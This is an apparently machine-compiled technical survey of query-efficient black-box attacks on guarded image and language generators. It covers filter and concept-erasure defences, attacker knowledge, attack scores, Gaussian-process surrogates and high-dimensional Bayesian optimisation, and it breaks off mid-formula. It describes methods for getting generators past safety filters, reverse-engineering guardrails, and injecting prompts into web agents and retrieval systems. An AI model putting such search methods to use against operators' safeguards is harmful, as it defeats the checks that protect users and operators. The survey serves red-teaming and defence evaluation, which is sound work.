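# Query-efficient black-box attacks on generative models when the defence is unknown

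## Background: guarded generative models and what an outsider can observe

A black-box attack on a generative model is a search for an input that makes the model produce something its operator tried to prevent. The attacker can send inputs and see outputs but cannot look inside the system. The attack is query-efficient if it succeeds after few attempts. Such attacks interest both malicious users and red teams, who are testers that try to make a system fail, usually with its owner's consent. Red teams use them because an outsider could also find a weakness that a tester finds in fifty attempts. Often the attacker does not know what kind of defence the operator has installed and has only the model's responses as evidence.

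### The generator and its defences

A generative model takes a request, called the prompt, and returns new text or pictures. A language model writes its answer one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. It computes a score, or logit, for every token in its vocabulary, turns the scores into probabilities, draws one token, adds it to the text and repeats the process.

Many image generators work by removing noise. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses on Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, describe the steps for Stable Diffusion, the open model on which most of the research in their survey ran. A text encoder turns the prompt into a list of numbers $c$. A second network starts from pure random noise and cleans it up over many steps, and a decoder turns the result into pixels. At step $t$, with the half-finished picture $z_t$, the noise estimate that the system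 uses is

$$\tilde\epsilon = \epsilon(z_t,\varnothing,t) + \alpha\,\big[\epsilon(z_t,c,t) - \epsilon(z_t,\varnothing,t)\big], \qquad \alpha > 1.$$

The first term is the network's estimate without the prompt. The bracket is the difference that the prompt makes, and $\alpha$ amplifies it, which pulls the picture towards what the user asked for. Because the process starts from random noise, the same prompt gives a different picture on each run unless the user can keep the noise fixed. Not every product follows this design. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT‑4o System Card* (2025) describes an image generator embedded in the chat model.

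OpenAI says its users make 4 billion images a week, according to Mediasat's *OpenAI’s new Images 2.6 model can create animated GIFs* (2026). The operator puts a defence between the user and the model, and it can sit in three places.

A prompt filter checks each request before it reaches the model. The simplest kind is a blocklist, which looks for forbidden words. A classifier evaluates the meaning of the whole prompt, so it can stop a request that contains no forbidden word.

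An output filter checks the text or picture after the model has finished generating it, and withholds it from the user if it breaks the rules.

Inside the model, the developer changes what it tends to produce. For language models, this usually means safety training, in which the model is trained further on examples of harmful requests and attacks so that it learns to resist them. For image models, a common method is concept erasure. *Metaphor-based Jailbreak Attacks on Text-to-Image Models* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes two versions. ESD retrains the network so that its noise estimate for a sensitive prompt matches its estimate for a harmless one. SLD leaves the weights unchanged and pushes the image away from a fixed list of concepts, such as blood, at each denoising step.

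A commercial product typically has several of these defences. According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card* (September 2026), a language model first checks the request against policy and can refuse it. A separate safety model then checks all text and images entering the generator, and checks the resulting picture before the user sees it. OpenAI also filters the training data, which is a defence inside the model. Microsoft's *MAI Image 2.6 Model Card* likewise lists filters on both prompts and outputs.

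OpenAI tested this arrangement with prompts it had written to draw out forbidden images. For one of the two models in the release, 77.0% of the prompts ended in a safe picture, 21.9% in a block and 1.09% in an unsafe picture that a user would have seen. The results varied widely by subject. Of the sexual prompts, 89.1% ended in a block and 10.4% in a safe picture, while 9.2% of the political prompts ended in a block and 90.4% in a safe picture. An outsider probing the product would therefore mostly see refusals on sexual subjects and safe pictures on political ones. The figures come from a fixed set of deliberately hard prompts with automatic labels, so they don't show how the system would handle ordinary traffic or an attacker who changes the prompt after each failure.

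Adding layers of defence can prevent more policy violations, but it can also block more legitimate requests. OpenAI tested its 2025 image generator by replaying thousands of conversations from human red teamers. With prompt and output blocking alone, the system avoided a policy violation in 95.5% of cases and correctly served 94.1% of the requests that were within the rules. When the chat model could also refuse requests, the system avoided violations in 97.1% of cases but served only 85.6% of the requests that were within the rules.

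### What comes back from a query

Zhang, Wang and colleagues put the outsider's position into a short formal picture. Let $M$ be the generator, $x$ a prompt and $F$ the defence. A prompt filter returns either nothing or the image $M(x)$. An image filter does the same, except that it decides after looking at $M(x)$. An internal defence always returns an image, but from an altered model $M'$. A query, meaning one input and the response to it, therefore has three possible results:

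$$\mathrm{Query}(x) \in \{\text{None},\; M(x),\; M'(x)\}.$$

The user, however, sees only the image, not which model produced it. Zhang and colleagues therefore write $M(x)$ for both kinds of image, which leaves only two possible results, an image or nothing.

The searcher must often guess which defence, if any, affected the output. If the system returns nothing, a filter may have blocked either the prompt or the finished picture. If it returns a harmless picture, concept erasure may have worked, the model may have misunderstood the prompt, or the random noise may have produced a harmless picture by chance. Some products also rewrite the prompt before it reaches the model, which looks like an internal defence from outside. XSafeAI's *A Safety Report* found that Google's Nano Banana Pro quietly modifies prompts to make the images safer, while ByteDance's Seedream 4.5 tends either to block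 a request or to let it through unaltered.

The formal account is too pessimistic about what an outsider can observe in some real systems. Developers reach a commercial model through an API, an interface for programs, which can report more than whether an image was produced. Google Cloud's documentation for its Gemini image models lists different signals for a refusal by the model, a blocked prompt and a blocked image, along with numerical codes that give the category of the offence and whether the filter flagged the input or the output. For Imagen, another Google image generator, an error message points to the input filter, and Google Cloud's *Responsible AI and usage guidelines for Imagen* explains that if a customer receives fewer images than requested, the output filter blocked the rest. Developers can also request rounded safety scores for the input and output, according to Google Cloud's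 *Configure Responsible AI safety settings*. OpenAI's *Moderation* documentation describes similar scores that developers can get alongside the text a model generates.

All of this goes to the developer, though. Someone using the developer's app sees only what the app passes on, which may be the same apology for every kind of failure. So the assumption that the user cannot tell the defences apart fits consumer apps better than direct API access, where an attacker may have more information than the formula accounts for.

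### How much one query reveals

Researchers sort attackers by what they can see of the target. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, a study of defences for language models, use three levels:

- **White-box access.** The attacker has the model's architecture and weights, can watch its internal states and can compute gradients.
- **Black-box access with scores.** The attacker sends inputs and receives the model's scores for all possible tokens or labels, perhaps with the final output as well.
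- **Black-box access with outputs only.** The attacker receives the finished text, or a bare label, and nothing about how close the model came to a different answer.

To see how much the levels differ, take a quantity $s(x)$ that the attacker wants to raise, where the input $x$ consists of $d$ numbers. With white-box access, one forward and one backward pass through the model give all $d$ partial derivatives, that is, how $s$ responds to a small change in each number. With scores alone, the attacker learns the value $s(x)$ and has to estimate each derivative by nudging one number at a time:

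$$\frac{\partial s}{\partial x_i} \approx \frac{s(x + h e_i) - s(x)}{h},$$

where $e_i$ changes only the $i$-th number and $h$ is a small step. That takes $d+1$ queries for one gradient. A colour picture of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 numbers, so the naive method is hopeless under any realistic limit, and much of the research on black-box attacks has gone into needing fewer queries than this.

Scores still help a great deal, because they can change before the output does. If the probability of a refusal falls from 99% on one attempt to 90% on the next, the model may refuse both times, and an attacker who sees only the outputs cannot tell the attempts apart. A label from a list of $N$ carries at most $\log_2 N$ bits of information, so a yes or no carries at most one bit.

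A successful query gives an attacker more information from a generator than from a classifier, because an image generator returns an entire picture. The attacker can examine that picture with other software and compute a score, even though the target supplied none. A blocked query, however, reveals only that it was blocked.

Better access also does not guarantee an easier attack. A gradient describes the effect of small continuous changes, but a prompt consists of separate words, so an attacker cannot move it a hundredth of the way from "cat" to "dog". Nasr and colleagues consider current gradient-based attacks on language models unreliable and generally recommend methods that work directly on text.

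### An umbrella as the forbidden object

Suppose an operator has banned pictures of umbrellas from its image generator's output. A tester wants to know whether any prompt will produce one anyway. The system refuses the prompt "umbrella", so the tester prepares several others and tries them in turn.

The tester needs a number that says how well each attempt did. This is the attack score, and Zhang and colleagues define theirs as

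$$O(x) = \mathrm{Sim}\big(M(x),\, x_{\text{target}}\big)\cdot \mathbb{1}\big[\mathrm{Query}(x)\neq \text{None}\big].$$

The first factor measures how well the picture matches a description of the goal, here "an umbrella". The tester never sends this description to the guarded generator, only to CLIP, a separate model that turns pictures and captions into vectors. The similarity is the cosine of the angle between the picture's vector and the description's vector. Zhang and colleagues let the search stop when the similarity passes 0.26. The second factor is 1 if the generator returns a picture and 0 if not.

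Suppose the tester's first prompt is blocked and scores 0. The second produces a walker in a raincoat and scores 0.19. The third produces a walker under an umbrella, scores 0.29 and ends the search. A surrogate model predicts the scores of untried prompts from those already tried, and using one could have led the tester to try the third prompt before the second. The generator starts from fresh noise each time, so the third prompt might score lower on another run.

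The judge is the classifier, model or person that decides whether an attack has made the target fail. Its verdict can differ from the attack score. For example, CLIP might give a large mushroom a good score as an umbrella, and a search that optimises the score heavily will tend to find such mistakes. Zhang and colleagues use separate image detectors and a multimodal language model (one that reads pictures as well as text) to judge the results of a search guided by CLIP. Nasr and colleagues checked all their successful attacks by hand to make sure none had merely exploited a scoring error.

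The query budget is the largest number of queries that the tester may make. The attack success rate is the share of either attempts or targets for which the judge records a success, so interpreting it requires knowing which is counted. Suppose the tester has five forbidden objects and a budget of ten queries for each. Four objects appear, after 3, 5, 2 and 6 queries, and the fifth does not appear in any of its ten. The success rate is 80% by target (4 of 5 objects) but about 15% by attempt (4 of 26 queries). A larger budget could raise the first figure while lowering the second.

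Zhang and colleagues also report a bypass rate, the share of the attack's prompts for which the system returns any picture. The raincoat counts as a bypass but not as a success. They omit the bypass rate for purely internal defences, which never block anything.

### From image classifiers to generators

Attacks of this kind began with image classifiers. *SoK* (Suya, Suri and colleagues, 2023), a survey of 164 black-box attacks, starts its history in 2014 with the first paper on adversarial examples for deep neural networks. The attacker adds a small change $\delta$ to a picture $x$ so that the classifier gives it a wrong label, and keeps the change within a limit, $\lVert\delta\rVert_p \le \epsilon$, so that nobody notices. Most early work assumed white-box access, and attackers without it had two main options. In a transfer attack, they built or borrowed a substitute model, attacked that,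 and hoped that the same picture would fool the target too. (In papers on classifiers, the substitute is often called a surrogate, which is easy to confuse with the score predictor above.) In a query-based attack, they worked on the target itself, at first by estimating gradients one coordinate at a time, and later with random directions, which took fewer queries, evolutionary search and Bayesian optimisation. Hybrid attacks used a substitute to choose good starting points and then refined them with queries.

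The results depended heavily on the feedback. When attackers could see scores for every label and any wrong label counted as success, many attacks needed fewer than 100 queries. Suya and colleagues allowed 100,000 queries for the harder task of forcing one particular label with only the top score visible. In that comparison, an attack that used only the label mostly beat two attacks designed to exploit the score, so a good search method mattered more than the extra information.

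Researchers later applied these techniques to language models, and Nasr and colleagues argue that they did so too literally. GCG, a gradient-based attack from 2023, uses 256,000 queries (500 steps of 512 queries each) to optimise a string of 20 tokens. Skilled people still routinely outdid the automated methods by trial and error. Attacks on image generators raised the same questions about transfer and queries, but the problem differs in two ways. The attacker may rewrite the whole prompt instead of making a change too small to see, and a judge is needed because there is no correct label to compare the output with. The practical limits on queries that Suya and colleagues list for classifiers also apply here. The provider caps the rate of requests, each request costs money, and a long run of failures may attract attention.

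## What it means to attack without knowing the defence

Researchers use the phrase "does not know the defence" for at least four situations. The attacker may not know that a defence exists, may not know what type it is, or may not know its settings. The attacker may also know all of this but run an attack that does not use it.

*AlcaTRAz* (2026) studies a defence that rewrites each prompt before it reaches a language model. The paper's "defence-unaware" attacker writes prompts against the undefended model and does not know that the defence exists. The contestants whom Nasr and colleagues recruited were in much the same position, because nobody told them that some of the models might have defences.

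Zhang and colleagues describe an attacker who can tell when the system blocks an attempt but does not know what type of defence it uses. They argue that earlier attacks on image generators assume a particular type. Some disguise sensitive words to get past filters, and others try to recover a concept that the developer has erased from the model. In their view, neither kind of attack works reliably against an unknown defence.

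An attacker who knows the type of defence may still not know its settings. *Blacklight* (2020) presents a defence for image classifiers that stores hashed fingerprints of past queries and looks for matches, which reveal an attack in progress. A "skilled" attacker knows that Blacklight is running but not its detailed settings. An "oracle" attacker also knows the settings and lacks only the salts, which are random values mixed into the hashes.

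Some details of a defence help an attacker much more than others. *Persona Guardrail* (2026) gave automated attackers three levels of information about its guardrail, which works from a list of allowed intents. Knowing the exact wording of the list helped the attackers most, while knowing the underlying model added nothing once they knew there was a guardrail. This ranking is tentative because the attacking models refused to write between 17% and 71% of the opening attacks.

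Finally, an attacker may know the defence but not use that knowledge. Nasr and colleagues complain that researchers often test their own defences with an unmodified standard attack such as GCG. An attack is defence-agnostic if its design uses no information about which defence is in place, so unmodified GCG qualifies even when the people running it know everything about the defence.

### Access to the model is a separate matter

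An attacker's knowledge of the defence is independent of how much of the model they can see. Suya and colleagues sort black-box attacks by whether the attacker can make queries and adjust them, how detailed the responses are, and the quality and quantity of the attacker's starting data. They do not sort attacks by what the attacker knows about the defence.

Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, compared attackers who knew about a defence with attackers who did not. The defences were detectors that flag doctored pictures sent to an image classifier. Their "zero-knowledge" attacker has full access to the classifier, including its gradients, but does not know that there is a detector. Their "perfect-knowledge" attacker also has the detector's parameters. On handwritten digits, one detector caught 98% of the zero-knowledge attacker's pictures. The perfect-knowledge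 attacker got past it every time, with only slightly larger changes to the pictures.

*Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection* (2026) includes the opposite case. In it, attackers put misleading pop-ups on web pages that AI agents browse for users. One of these attackers knows the defence's inputs, prompts and decision rules but has no access to weights or gradients, and can only submit attempts and see the responses.

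| | Does not know the defence | Knows the defence's design |
|---|---|---|
| White-box access to the model | Carlini and Wagner: the attacker has the classifier's gradients but is unaware of the detector | Carlini and Wagner: the attacker has the parameters of both classifier and detector |
| Black-box access to the model | Zhang and colleagues: the attacker sees an image or a block and does not know the type of defence | *Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection*: the attacker knows the decision rules and sees only responses |

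### Four kinds of attack

We can compare the attacks that evaluators use by whether an attack uses earlier responses to choose its next input, and whether its designer used knowledge of the defence. Let $x_k$ be the $k$-th input, $r_k$ the response to it, and $H_k = (x_1, r_1, \dots, x_k, r_k)$ everything the attacker has seen after $k$ queries.

A static list of old attacks ignores $H_k$: the tester sends every prompt on the list, whatever comes back. A transfer attack ignores it too, but the attacker makes new inputs by working on a substitute model. Under the definition that Awad, Mohamed and Gomaa (2025), in *Defense That Attacks*, give, the attacker sends the target no queries at all while making them. A generic search uses the responses:

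$$x_{k+1} = A(H_k).$$

Here $A$ is the search procedure, which stays the same whatever the defence. The defence $D$ still influences the search, but only through the responses in $H_k$. In a defence-aware attack the procedure itself depends on the defence:

$$x_{k+1} = A_D(H_k).$$

A defence-aware attacker does not always need to learn from the system's responses. *TriShieldRAG* (2026) describes an attack on a system that looks up documents before it answers a question. The attacker knows that one of the system's checks looks for text that repeats the user's question word for word, so they plant a false document in the collection that leaves the question out. The attack involves no queries and no optimisation.

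A transfer attacker can also use knowledge of a defence, for instance to choose the substitute. Awad and colleagues attacked image classifiers hardened by adversarial training (training on doctored pictures). Pictures made on an ordinary substitute left the hardened targets 48.09% accurate on average, while pictures made on a hardened substitute left them 13.16% accurate. The attacker did not need to know about the defence in this case, though, because hardened substitutes also did more damage to ordinary targets, leaving them 26.58% accurate, compared with 32.88% for ordinary substitutes.

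### Two meanings of "adaptive"

Researchers call an attack "adaptive" if it is designed around a particular defence or if it learns from the target's responses. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) uses the first meaning, in which the attacker builds the attack after the defence is complete, using knowledge of it. Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues do the same in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020). Zhang and colleagues use "adaptively" in the second sense, for a search that chooses its next prompt based on earlier results. *The Adaptive Arms Race* (2023) proposes calling an attack "adapted" if it is equipped to get round a known defence and "self-adaptive" if it reconfigures itself as it runs.

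Using "adaptive" to mean designed for a particular defence suited research on image classifiers, where most attacks already learned from feedback. Carlini and Wagner's zero-knowledge attack follows the classifier's gradient at each step, yet they call only the version with a new objective adaptive. Many tests of language models use fixed lists of prompts, so any search that reacts to its target looks adaptive by comparison.

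The ambiguity can make an experiment hard to interpret. In the web-agent benchmark, the "non-adaptive" attacker does not know the defence and always uses the same pop-up. The "adaptive" attacker knows the defence and can also revise the attack over up to ten rounds of feedback. If the adaptive attacker does better, it is unclear whether the knowledge or the feedback made the difference. Testing a third attacker that receives feedback but does not know the defence would separate the two effects.

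An attack designed around one defence can also stop being adaptive, in the design sense, when it is used against another. Tramèr and colleagues broke thirteen published defences, although the developers of almost all of them had run adaptive tests. A common fault in those tests was to reuse an attack that had beaten an earlier defence without considering how to change it for the new one.

Tramèr and colleagues concluded that nobody can automate the redesign. Language models have made that less certain. For one of their attacks, Nasr and colleagues gave a language model the methods section of the paper on each defence, and trained it to write attacks by reinforcement learning on the responses. The researchers still did part of the redesign themselves by choosing a scoring rule to suit each defence.

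### Hard cases

An attacker who sees a filter's confidence score for whether an input is malicious knows that the system has a filter, and so knows the type of defence. The attack is still defence-agnostic if its search treats the score as just a more informative response and would run unchanged on a system with no filter. It is defence-aware if its attack score includes a term for the filter's confidence, because that term presupposes a filter. Nasr and colleagues gave their search both the confidence scores and the verdicts of the detectors they tested, which makes it a borderline case. The search can accept almost any kind of feedback, but the researchers chose this kind because the defence was a detector.

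*PIPES* (2026), a study of defences for AI agents, gives the attacker even more information. The attacker has up to ten attempts and sees the defence's reasoning and verdict after each failed one. The researchers gave the attacker this privileged view to make the test as hard as they could for the defence, so success under these conditions does not show that a member of the public could do the same.

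In the method of Zhang and colleagues, the attacker keeps a memory of prompts that worked against the same system and uses them as examples for new ones. The attack remains defence-agnostic because the memory contains only inputs that earlier responses showed to work. The memory in effect makes $H_k$ longer. The attack would become defence-aware if a person filled the memory with prompts chosen because they beat the defence in question.

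The memory changes how to read the results, because an attack that takes three queries on the fiftieth target has also benefited from every query made on the first forty-nine. The attacker can also learn how the defence works. *Black-Box Guardrail Reverse-engineering Attack* (2025) describes how an attacker can gain a working knowledge of a hidden guardrail by training an imitation of it from the system's responses.

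Tuning is harder to classify, because the knowledge enters before the attack begins. Suppose the designers of an attack try many versions on the defences $D_1, \dots, D_n$, keep the best one, and then report its success on the same defences. They have chosen

$$A^{*} = \arg\max_{A} \sum_{i=1}^{n} s(A, D_i),$$

where $s(A, D_i)$ is the success rate of version $A$ against defence $D_i$. The winning version depends on these defences, so it is not defence-agnostic towards them, even if it receives no information about them when it runs. It can still be defence-agnostic towards a defence that played no part in the choice. The designers have made the same mistake as someone who tests a model on its training data, and they can avoid it in the same way, by keeping some defences aside until the design is final.

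How serious this is depends on how many choices the researchers made. Nasr and colleagues compared two search algorithms, found one did better in a few settings, and used it everywhere without further tuning. A single choice between two options leaves little room to fit the attack to the defences. But for each defence, they also picked the kind of attack they thought most likely to beat it, which uses knowledge of the defence even where the attack itself is generic.

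### Should a tester assume that the attacker knows?

Security practice traditionally assumes that the attacker knows the defence's design. In 1883 Auguste Kerckhoffs wrote that a military cipher should be able to fall into enemy hands without causing trouble. Its users keep the key secret and assume that the enemy has the design. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019) applies this principle to machine learning and recommends that testers assume the attacker has complete knowledge of the defence's inner workings, though some limited information may stay secret. Blacklight's salts are like a key. The system draws new ones whenever its database resets, so a leak does only temporary damage, whereas an operator cannot replace a whole design every time it leaks.

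One argument for the principle is that secrets are hard to keep. *Security Evaluation of Support Vector Machines in Adversarial Environments* (2014) warns that a defence that is safe only while attackers do not know its learning algorithm may need more secrecy than is practical.

Park and Park (2026), in *The False Allure of "Security by Obscurity"*, offer a different argument, based on who looks for flaws. In their model, hackers choose which system to examine, and an open system is free to examine while a closed one is not. Malicious hackers generally gain more from a flaw than honest ones, who report it. Suppose a closed system costs 3 to examine, and finding a flaw is worth 2 to an honest hacker and 10 to a malicious one. The honest hacker then has no reason to look. Park and Park prove that, with enough hackers, a malicious one is more likely to be the first to find a flaw in a closed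 system than in an open one. The proof requires that at least some honest hackers can examine the open system for free, which may not hold for a product that charges for each query. The proof concerns whether to publish a design. An operator can keep its filters secret and still test them against people who know how they work.

The opposing argument is that real outsiders often do not know how the defence works. *Adversarial Attack on Attackers* (2022) describes attackers and defenders as "double-blind" and notes that discovering the defence takes extra queries. Its defence alters the scores that a classifier returns to mislead the attacker's search. After 100 queries, the classifier was 81.36% accurate with the defence and 39.38% without it. An attacker who guessed the trick and searched in the opposite direction reduced the defended classifier's accuracy to 57.31%. The defence still had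 some effect, but much of its benefit depended on the attacker not knowing the trick. A second version kept accuracy above 76% against the same countermove, but this is a weak test because the countermove exploits the first version's trick.

The argument for testing with full knowledge of a defence is that an informed attacker can always ignore the information, so a defence that resists every informed attack also resists every less informed one. But a tester can run only some of these attacks. Tramèr and colleagues found cases in which black-box methods worked better than gradients because the objective was hard to differentiate. A white-box test that relies on gradients alone could therefore miss a weakness that a less informed attacker would find.

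Testing without knowledge of the defence estimates what an attacker with no inside knowledge could do to a system today, and how many queries it would take. It may also be an outside tester's only option if the operator won't describe its filters. A successful attack is conclusive, because anyone who knows more could do the same. Carlini and Wagner start with the zero-knowledge attacker for this reason, since a detector that fails against this attacker will fail the harder tests too. A failed attack is much weaker evidence, because the next attacker may know more. The AlcaTRAz experiments use only fixed attacks by an attacker unaware of the defence, so the paper claims no robustness against anyone who knows the rewriting rule.

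Many evaluators consider both an attacker who doesn't know the defence and one who does. *AttriGuard* (2026), which deals with attacks on AI agents, calls an attacker who knows nothing about the defence "realistic" and one who knows everything about it unlikely, but includes the second as a stress test. *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) treats fixed attacks as a useful baseline, then considers attacks that take the deployed defence into account. Nasr and colleagues recommend that companies tell human red teams about every defence in the system, although they did not tell their own contestants.

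## Surrogate models that predict whether an attempt will succeed

Papers on black-box attacks use "surrogate" in two senses. In work on transfer attacks, such as that of Awad and colleagues, it means a model that the attacker works on in place of the target. In query-based search, it means a model that the attacker fits to past queries to predict attack scores.

A substitute model needs far more data. In *Contract And Conquer*, Chistyakova and Pautov (2026) build one to attack an image classifier. They sample 10,000 images, keep the 299 closest to the image they want to alter, add that image, and query the target for all 300 labels before attempting an attack. They then train a small network to give the same labels, use its gradients to find a change that makes the network mislabel the image, and try the altered image on the target. If the target still labels it correctly, they add the failed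 image to the training data, narrow the search region and train again.

Zhang and colleagues fit their first surrogate to five scored prompts. This number is not directly comparable with the figure for the substitute model, because that attack was on classifiers and this one is on image generators. The surrogate's task is also easier. A substitute has to resemble the target closely enough for its gradients to show how to change thousands of pixels, while a surrogate has one output and only needs to roughly rank a short list of candidates. If the ranking is wrong, the attacker wastes a query, adds the result to the data and refits the surrogate.

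### Gaussian process regression

Zhang and colleagues use Gaussian process regression, a standard method for predicting an unknown function from a few measurements. Suppose for now that every prompt is a list of numbers $x$. Let $f(x)$ be the average attack score of that prompt and $y$ the score from a single query:

$$y = f(x) + \varepsilon, \qquad \varepsilon \sim \mathcal{N}(0,\sigma^2).$$

The noise $\varepsilon$ is there because the generator can return a different picture each time.

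Before the first query the attacker has only a prior, which is a set of assumptions about what $f$ might look like. A Gaussian process is a prior in which the scores of any finite set of prompts have a joint normal distribution. It has a mean function $m(x)$, the score to expect without any data, and a kernel $k(x,x')$, the covariance between the scores of two prompts. A common choice is the squared-exponential kernel:

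$$k(x,x') = s^2 \exp\!\left(-\frac{\lVert x-x'\rVert^2}{2\ell^2}\right).$$

The signal deviation $s$ is how far scores typically are from the mean. The length scale $\ell$ controls how quickly the correlation between two scores falls as the distance between their prompts grows. With $\ell = 1$, the correlation is 0.88 at a distance of 0.5, 0.61 at a distance of 1 and 0.14 at a distance of 2.

Now suppose the attacker has tested one prompt $x_1$, seen the score $y_1$, and wants to predict the score of an untested prompt $x_*$. We can split the unknown score into the prior mean, a part proportional to the surprise in $y_1$, and a remainder $r$:

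$$f(x_*) = m(x_*) + a\,[\,y_1 - m(x_1)\,] + r.$$

We choose $a$ so that $r$ has no correlation with $y_1$, which requires

$$a = \frac{k(x_*,x_1)}{k(x_1,x_1)+\sigma^2}.$$

When two quantities are jointly normal and uncorrelated, they are independent, so $y_1$ carries no information about $r$. The best prediction leaves $r$ out, since its mean is zero, and the variance of $r$ is the uncertainty that remains:

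$$\mu(x_*) = m(x_*) + a\,[\,y_1 - m(x_1)\,], \qquad v(x_*) = k(x_*,x_*) - \frac{k(x_*,x_1)^2}{k(x_1,x_1)+\sigma^2}.$$

The same argument works for $n$ tested prompts. Let $\mathbf{y}$ and $\mathbf{m}$ hold their scores and prior means, $K$ their covariances with one another, and $\mathbf{k}_*$ their covariances with the untested prompt. Then

$$\mu(x_*) = m(x_*) + \mathbf{k}_*^{\top}(K+\sigma^2 I)^{-1}(\mathbf{y}-\mathbf{m}),$$

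$$v(x_*) = k(x_*,x_*) - \mathbf{k}_*^{\top}(K+\sigma^2 I)^{-1}\mathbf{k}_*.$$

These are the posterior mean and variance. The inverse matrix prevents double counting by making two nearly identical tested prompts share the weight that one of them would have had alone.

Suppose $\ell = 1$, $s = 0.1$, the prior mean is 0, there is no noise, and the only observation is a score of 0.20 for a prompt at $x = 0$. For an untested prompt at $x = 0.5$, the correlation is $e^{-0.125} \approx 0.88$, so the prediction is $0.88 \times 0.20 \approx 0.18$ and the standard deviation is $0.1\sqrt{1-0.88^2} \approx 0.047$. For a prompt at $x = 2$, the correlation is $e^{-2} \approx 0.14$, the prediction is about 0.03 and the standard deviation is about 0.099. The observation has roughly halved the uncertainty about the nearby prompt and barely changed it for the distant one. A selection rule such as expected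 improvement uses the prediction and the standard deviation to choose the next query.

Noise weakens these conclusions. If the noise in a single score has a standard deviation of 0.05, the prediction at $x = 0.5$ falls to 0.14 and its standard deviation rises to 0.061. Even for the tested prompt, the predicted average is 0.16 rather than 0.20, because part of a high score was probably due to noise.

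With the kernel held fixed, the observed scores affect the mean but not the variance. A query therefore reduces the uncertainty around it by the same amount whether the response was a near miss or a refusal.

### Fitting the kernel

The attacker does not know the right length scale or signal deviation in advance. The usual method is to choose the values that make the observed scores most probable, that is, to maximise the marginal likelihood. With a prior mean of zero and any noise included in $K$, its logarithm is

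$$\log p(\mathbf{y}\mid X,\theta) = -\tfrac12\,\mathbf{y}^{\top}K^{-1}\mathbf{y} - \tfrac12\log|K| - \tfrac{n}{2}\log 2\pi,$$

where $\theta$ stands for the kernel's settings. The term with $\mathbf{y}$ penalises settings that make the observed scores surprising. The determinant $|K|$ is large when the kernel allows many different patterns of scores, so its term penalises flexibility that the data do not need. (Zhang and colleagues write that they minimise this expression. They presumably mean its negative, since minimising it would pick the settings that explain the scores worst.)

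Suppose prompts at $x = 0$ and $x = 0.5$ score 0.20 and 0.18. With $s = 0.1$ and no noise, these scores are about eleven times as probable under a length scale of 1 as under a length scale of 0.1, so the fit favours the longer one and the surrogate uses each score to predict those of nearby prompts. If the second score is 0, the shorter length scale is more than 500 times as probable, and the known scores then barely help the surrogate predict the scores of untested prompts.

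One score can have this effect because there are so few scores. A search that starts from five observations has little evidence for its kernel settings, but the formulas for $\mu$ and $v$ treat those settings as certain. Early uncertainty estimates are therefore likely to be too small.

### Turning prompts into numbers

To measure the distance between prompts, a program must first convert them to numbers. A text encoder maps each prompt to a vector, called an embedding, and texts with similar meanings usually have embeddings that are close together. Zhang and colleagues use the text encoder of CLIP, the model that also scores their pictures.

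An embedding can have hundreds of coordinates, and the kernel works poorly with that many. Suppose two prompts differ by 0.5 in every coordinate and the length scale is 1. The correlation between their scores is 0.88 with one coordinate, 0.29 with ten, and about 0.000004 with a hundred. When correlations are this small, the result of one query is almost useless for predicting the next.

Zhang and colleagues shorten the embeddings by principal component analysis. The method finds the direction in which the prompts differ most, then the perpendicular direction in which they differ most, and so on, and keeps only the first few coordinates. Their pool has 49 prompts for each target, and 49 points can vary in at most 48 independent directions, however long the embedding is. Reducing the embeddings to 48 coordinates therefore loses no information, and any further reduction removes the smallest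 differences first.

Principal component analysis keeps the directions in which the embeddings vary most. It does not use the attack scores, so it may discard the one coordinate that would have predicted them. For example, if a tester has written prompts about umbrellas in many different places, the largest differences between the embeddings may reflect the setting, such as a beach, street or garden, while the word that triggers the filter contributes very little.

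Prompts can be converted into embeddings, but *BoLT* (Chew, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a set of test problems for optimisation methods, points out that an arbitrary point between two embeddings cannot be decoded back into a prompt. Its prompt task therefore offers a fixed pool of 5,014 prompts to choose from. Much other work on prompt optimisation also uses a fixed pool. Searching the continuous space itself, known as latent-space search, requires a model that can turn points back into text.

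### Searching in hundreds of dimensions

Shortening the embedding is one response to high dimensions, and research on Bayesian optimisation (search guided by a probabilistic surrogate) has produced several others. *Understanding High-Dimensional Bayesian Optimization* (2025) explains that the amount of data needed for a given precision grows exponentially with the number of dimensions. It also describes how fitting the surrogate can fail. Software usually adjusts the length scales by following the gradient of the likelihood, which can vanish in high dimensions. If the starting length scales are too short, all the correlations are close to zero, and lengthening the scales slightly has almost no effect on the likelihood.

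*We Still Don't Understand High-Dimensional Bayesian Optimization* (Doumont, Fan and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier work finding that naive versions of the method can do worse than random search beyond about ten dimensions. A simple fix is to increase the length scales in proportion to $\sqrt{d}$, where $d$ is the number of dimensions, to offset the growing distance between points.

Doumont and colleagues went further and used a kernel that can represent only linear functions. On its own this works badly, because a linear function is highest at the edge of the space and the search keeps proposing points there. They fixed this by first mapping the inputs onto a sphere, where every point is equally far from the centre. Surprisingly, the result matched the best existing methods on problems with 60 to more than 6,000 dimensions. When there are only about as many observations as dimensions, the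 data may not support anything more detailed than a linear model.

In *GRAPE*, Suwandi and Yin (2026) keep a flexible kernel but search locally. They rely on the fact that a Gaussian process over scores also gives a normal distribution for the slope of $f$, without any slope measurements. They minimise $f$, so they want the direction in which it falls fastest.

The search alternates between two stages. In the refinement stage it makes five queries, each at the point $z$ that is expected to reduce the uncertainty about the slope at the current position $x$ the most. The reduction is

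$$\alpha(z) = \frac{\lVert \nabla_x k_n(x,z)\rVert^2}{k_n(z,z)+\sigma^2},$$

where $k_n$ is the covariance after the $n$ queries so far. It has the same form as the variance reduction from a single observation, a squared covariance divided by a variance, but the covariance is now between the slope at $x$ and the score at $z$.

In the movement stage, the search chooses a direction. Suppose the slope along a direction $v$ has posterior mean $\mu_v$ and deviation $\sigma_v$, and let $\gamma = \mu_v/\sigma_v$. An earlier method chose the direction most likely to lead downhill. Suwandi and Yin choose the direction with the largest expected drop, given that it does lead downhill:

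$$P(v) = \sigma_v\left[\frac{\phi(\gamma)}{\Phi(-\gamma)} - \gamma\right],$$

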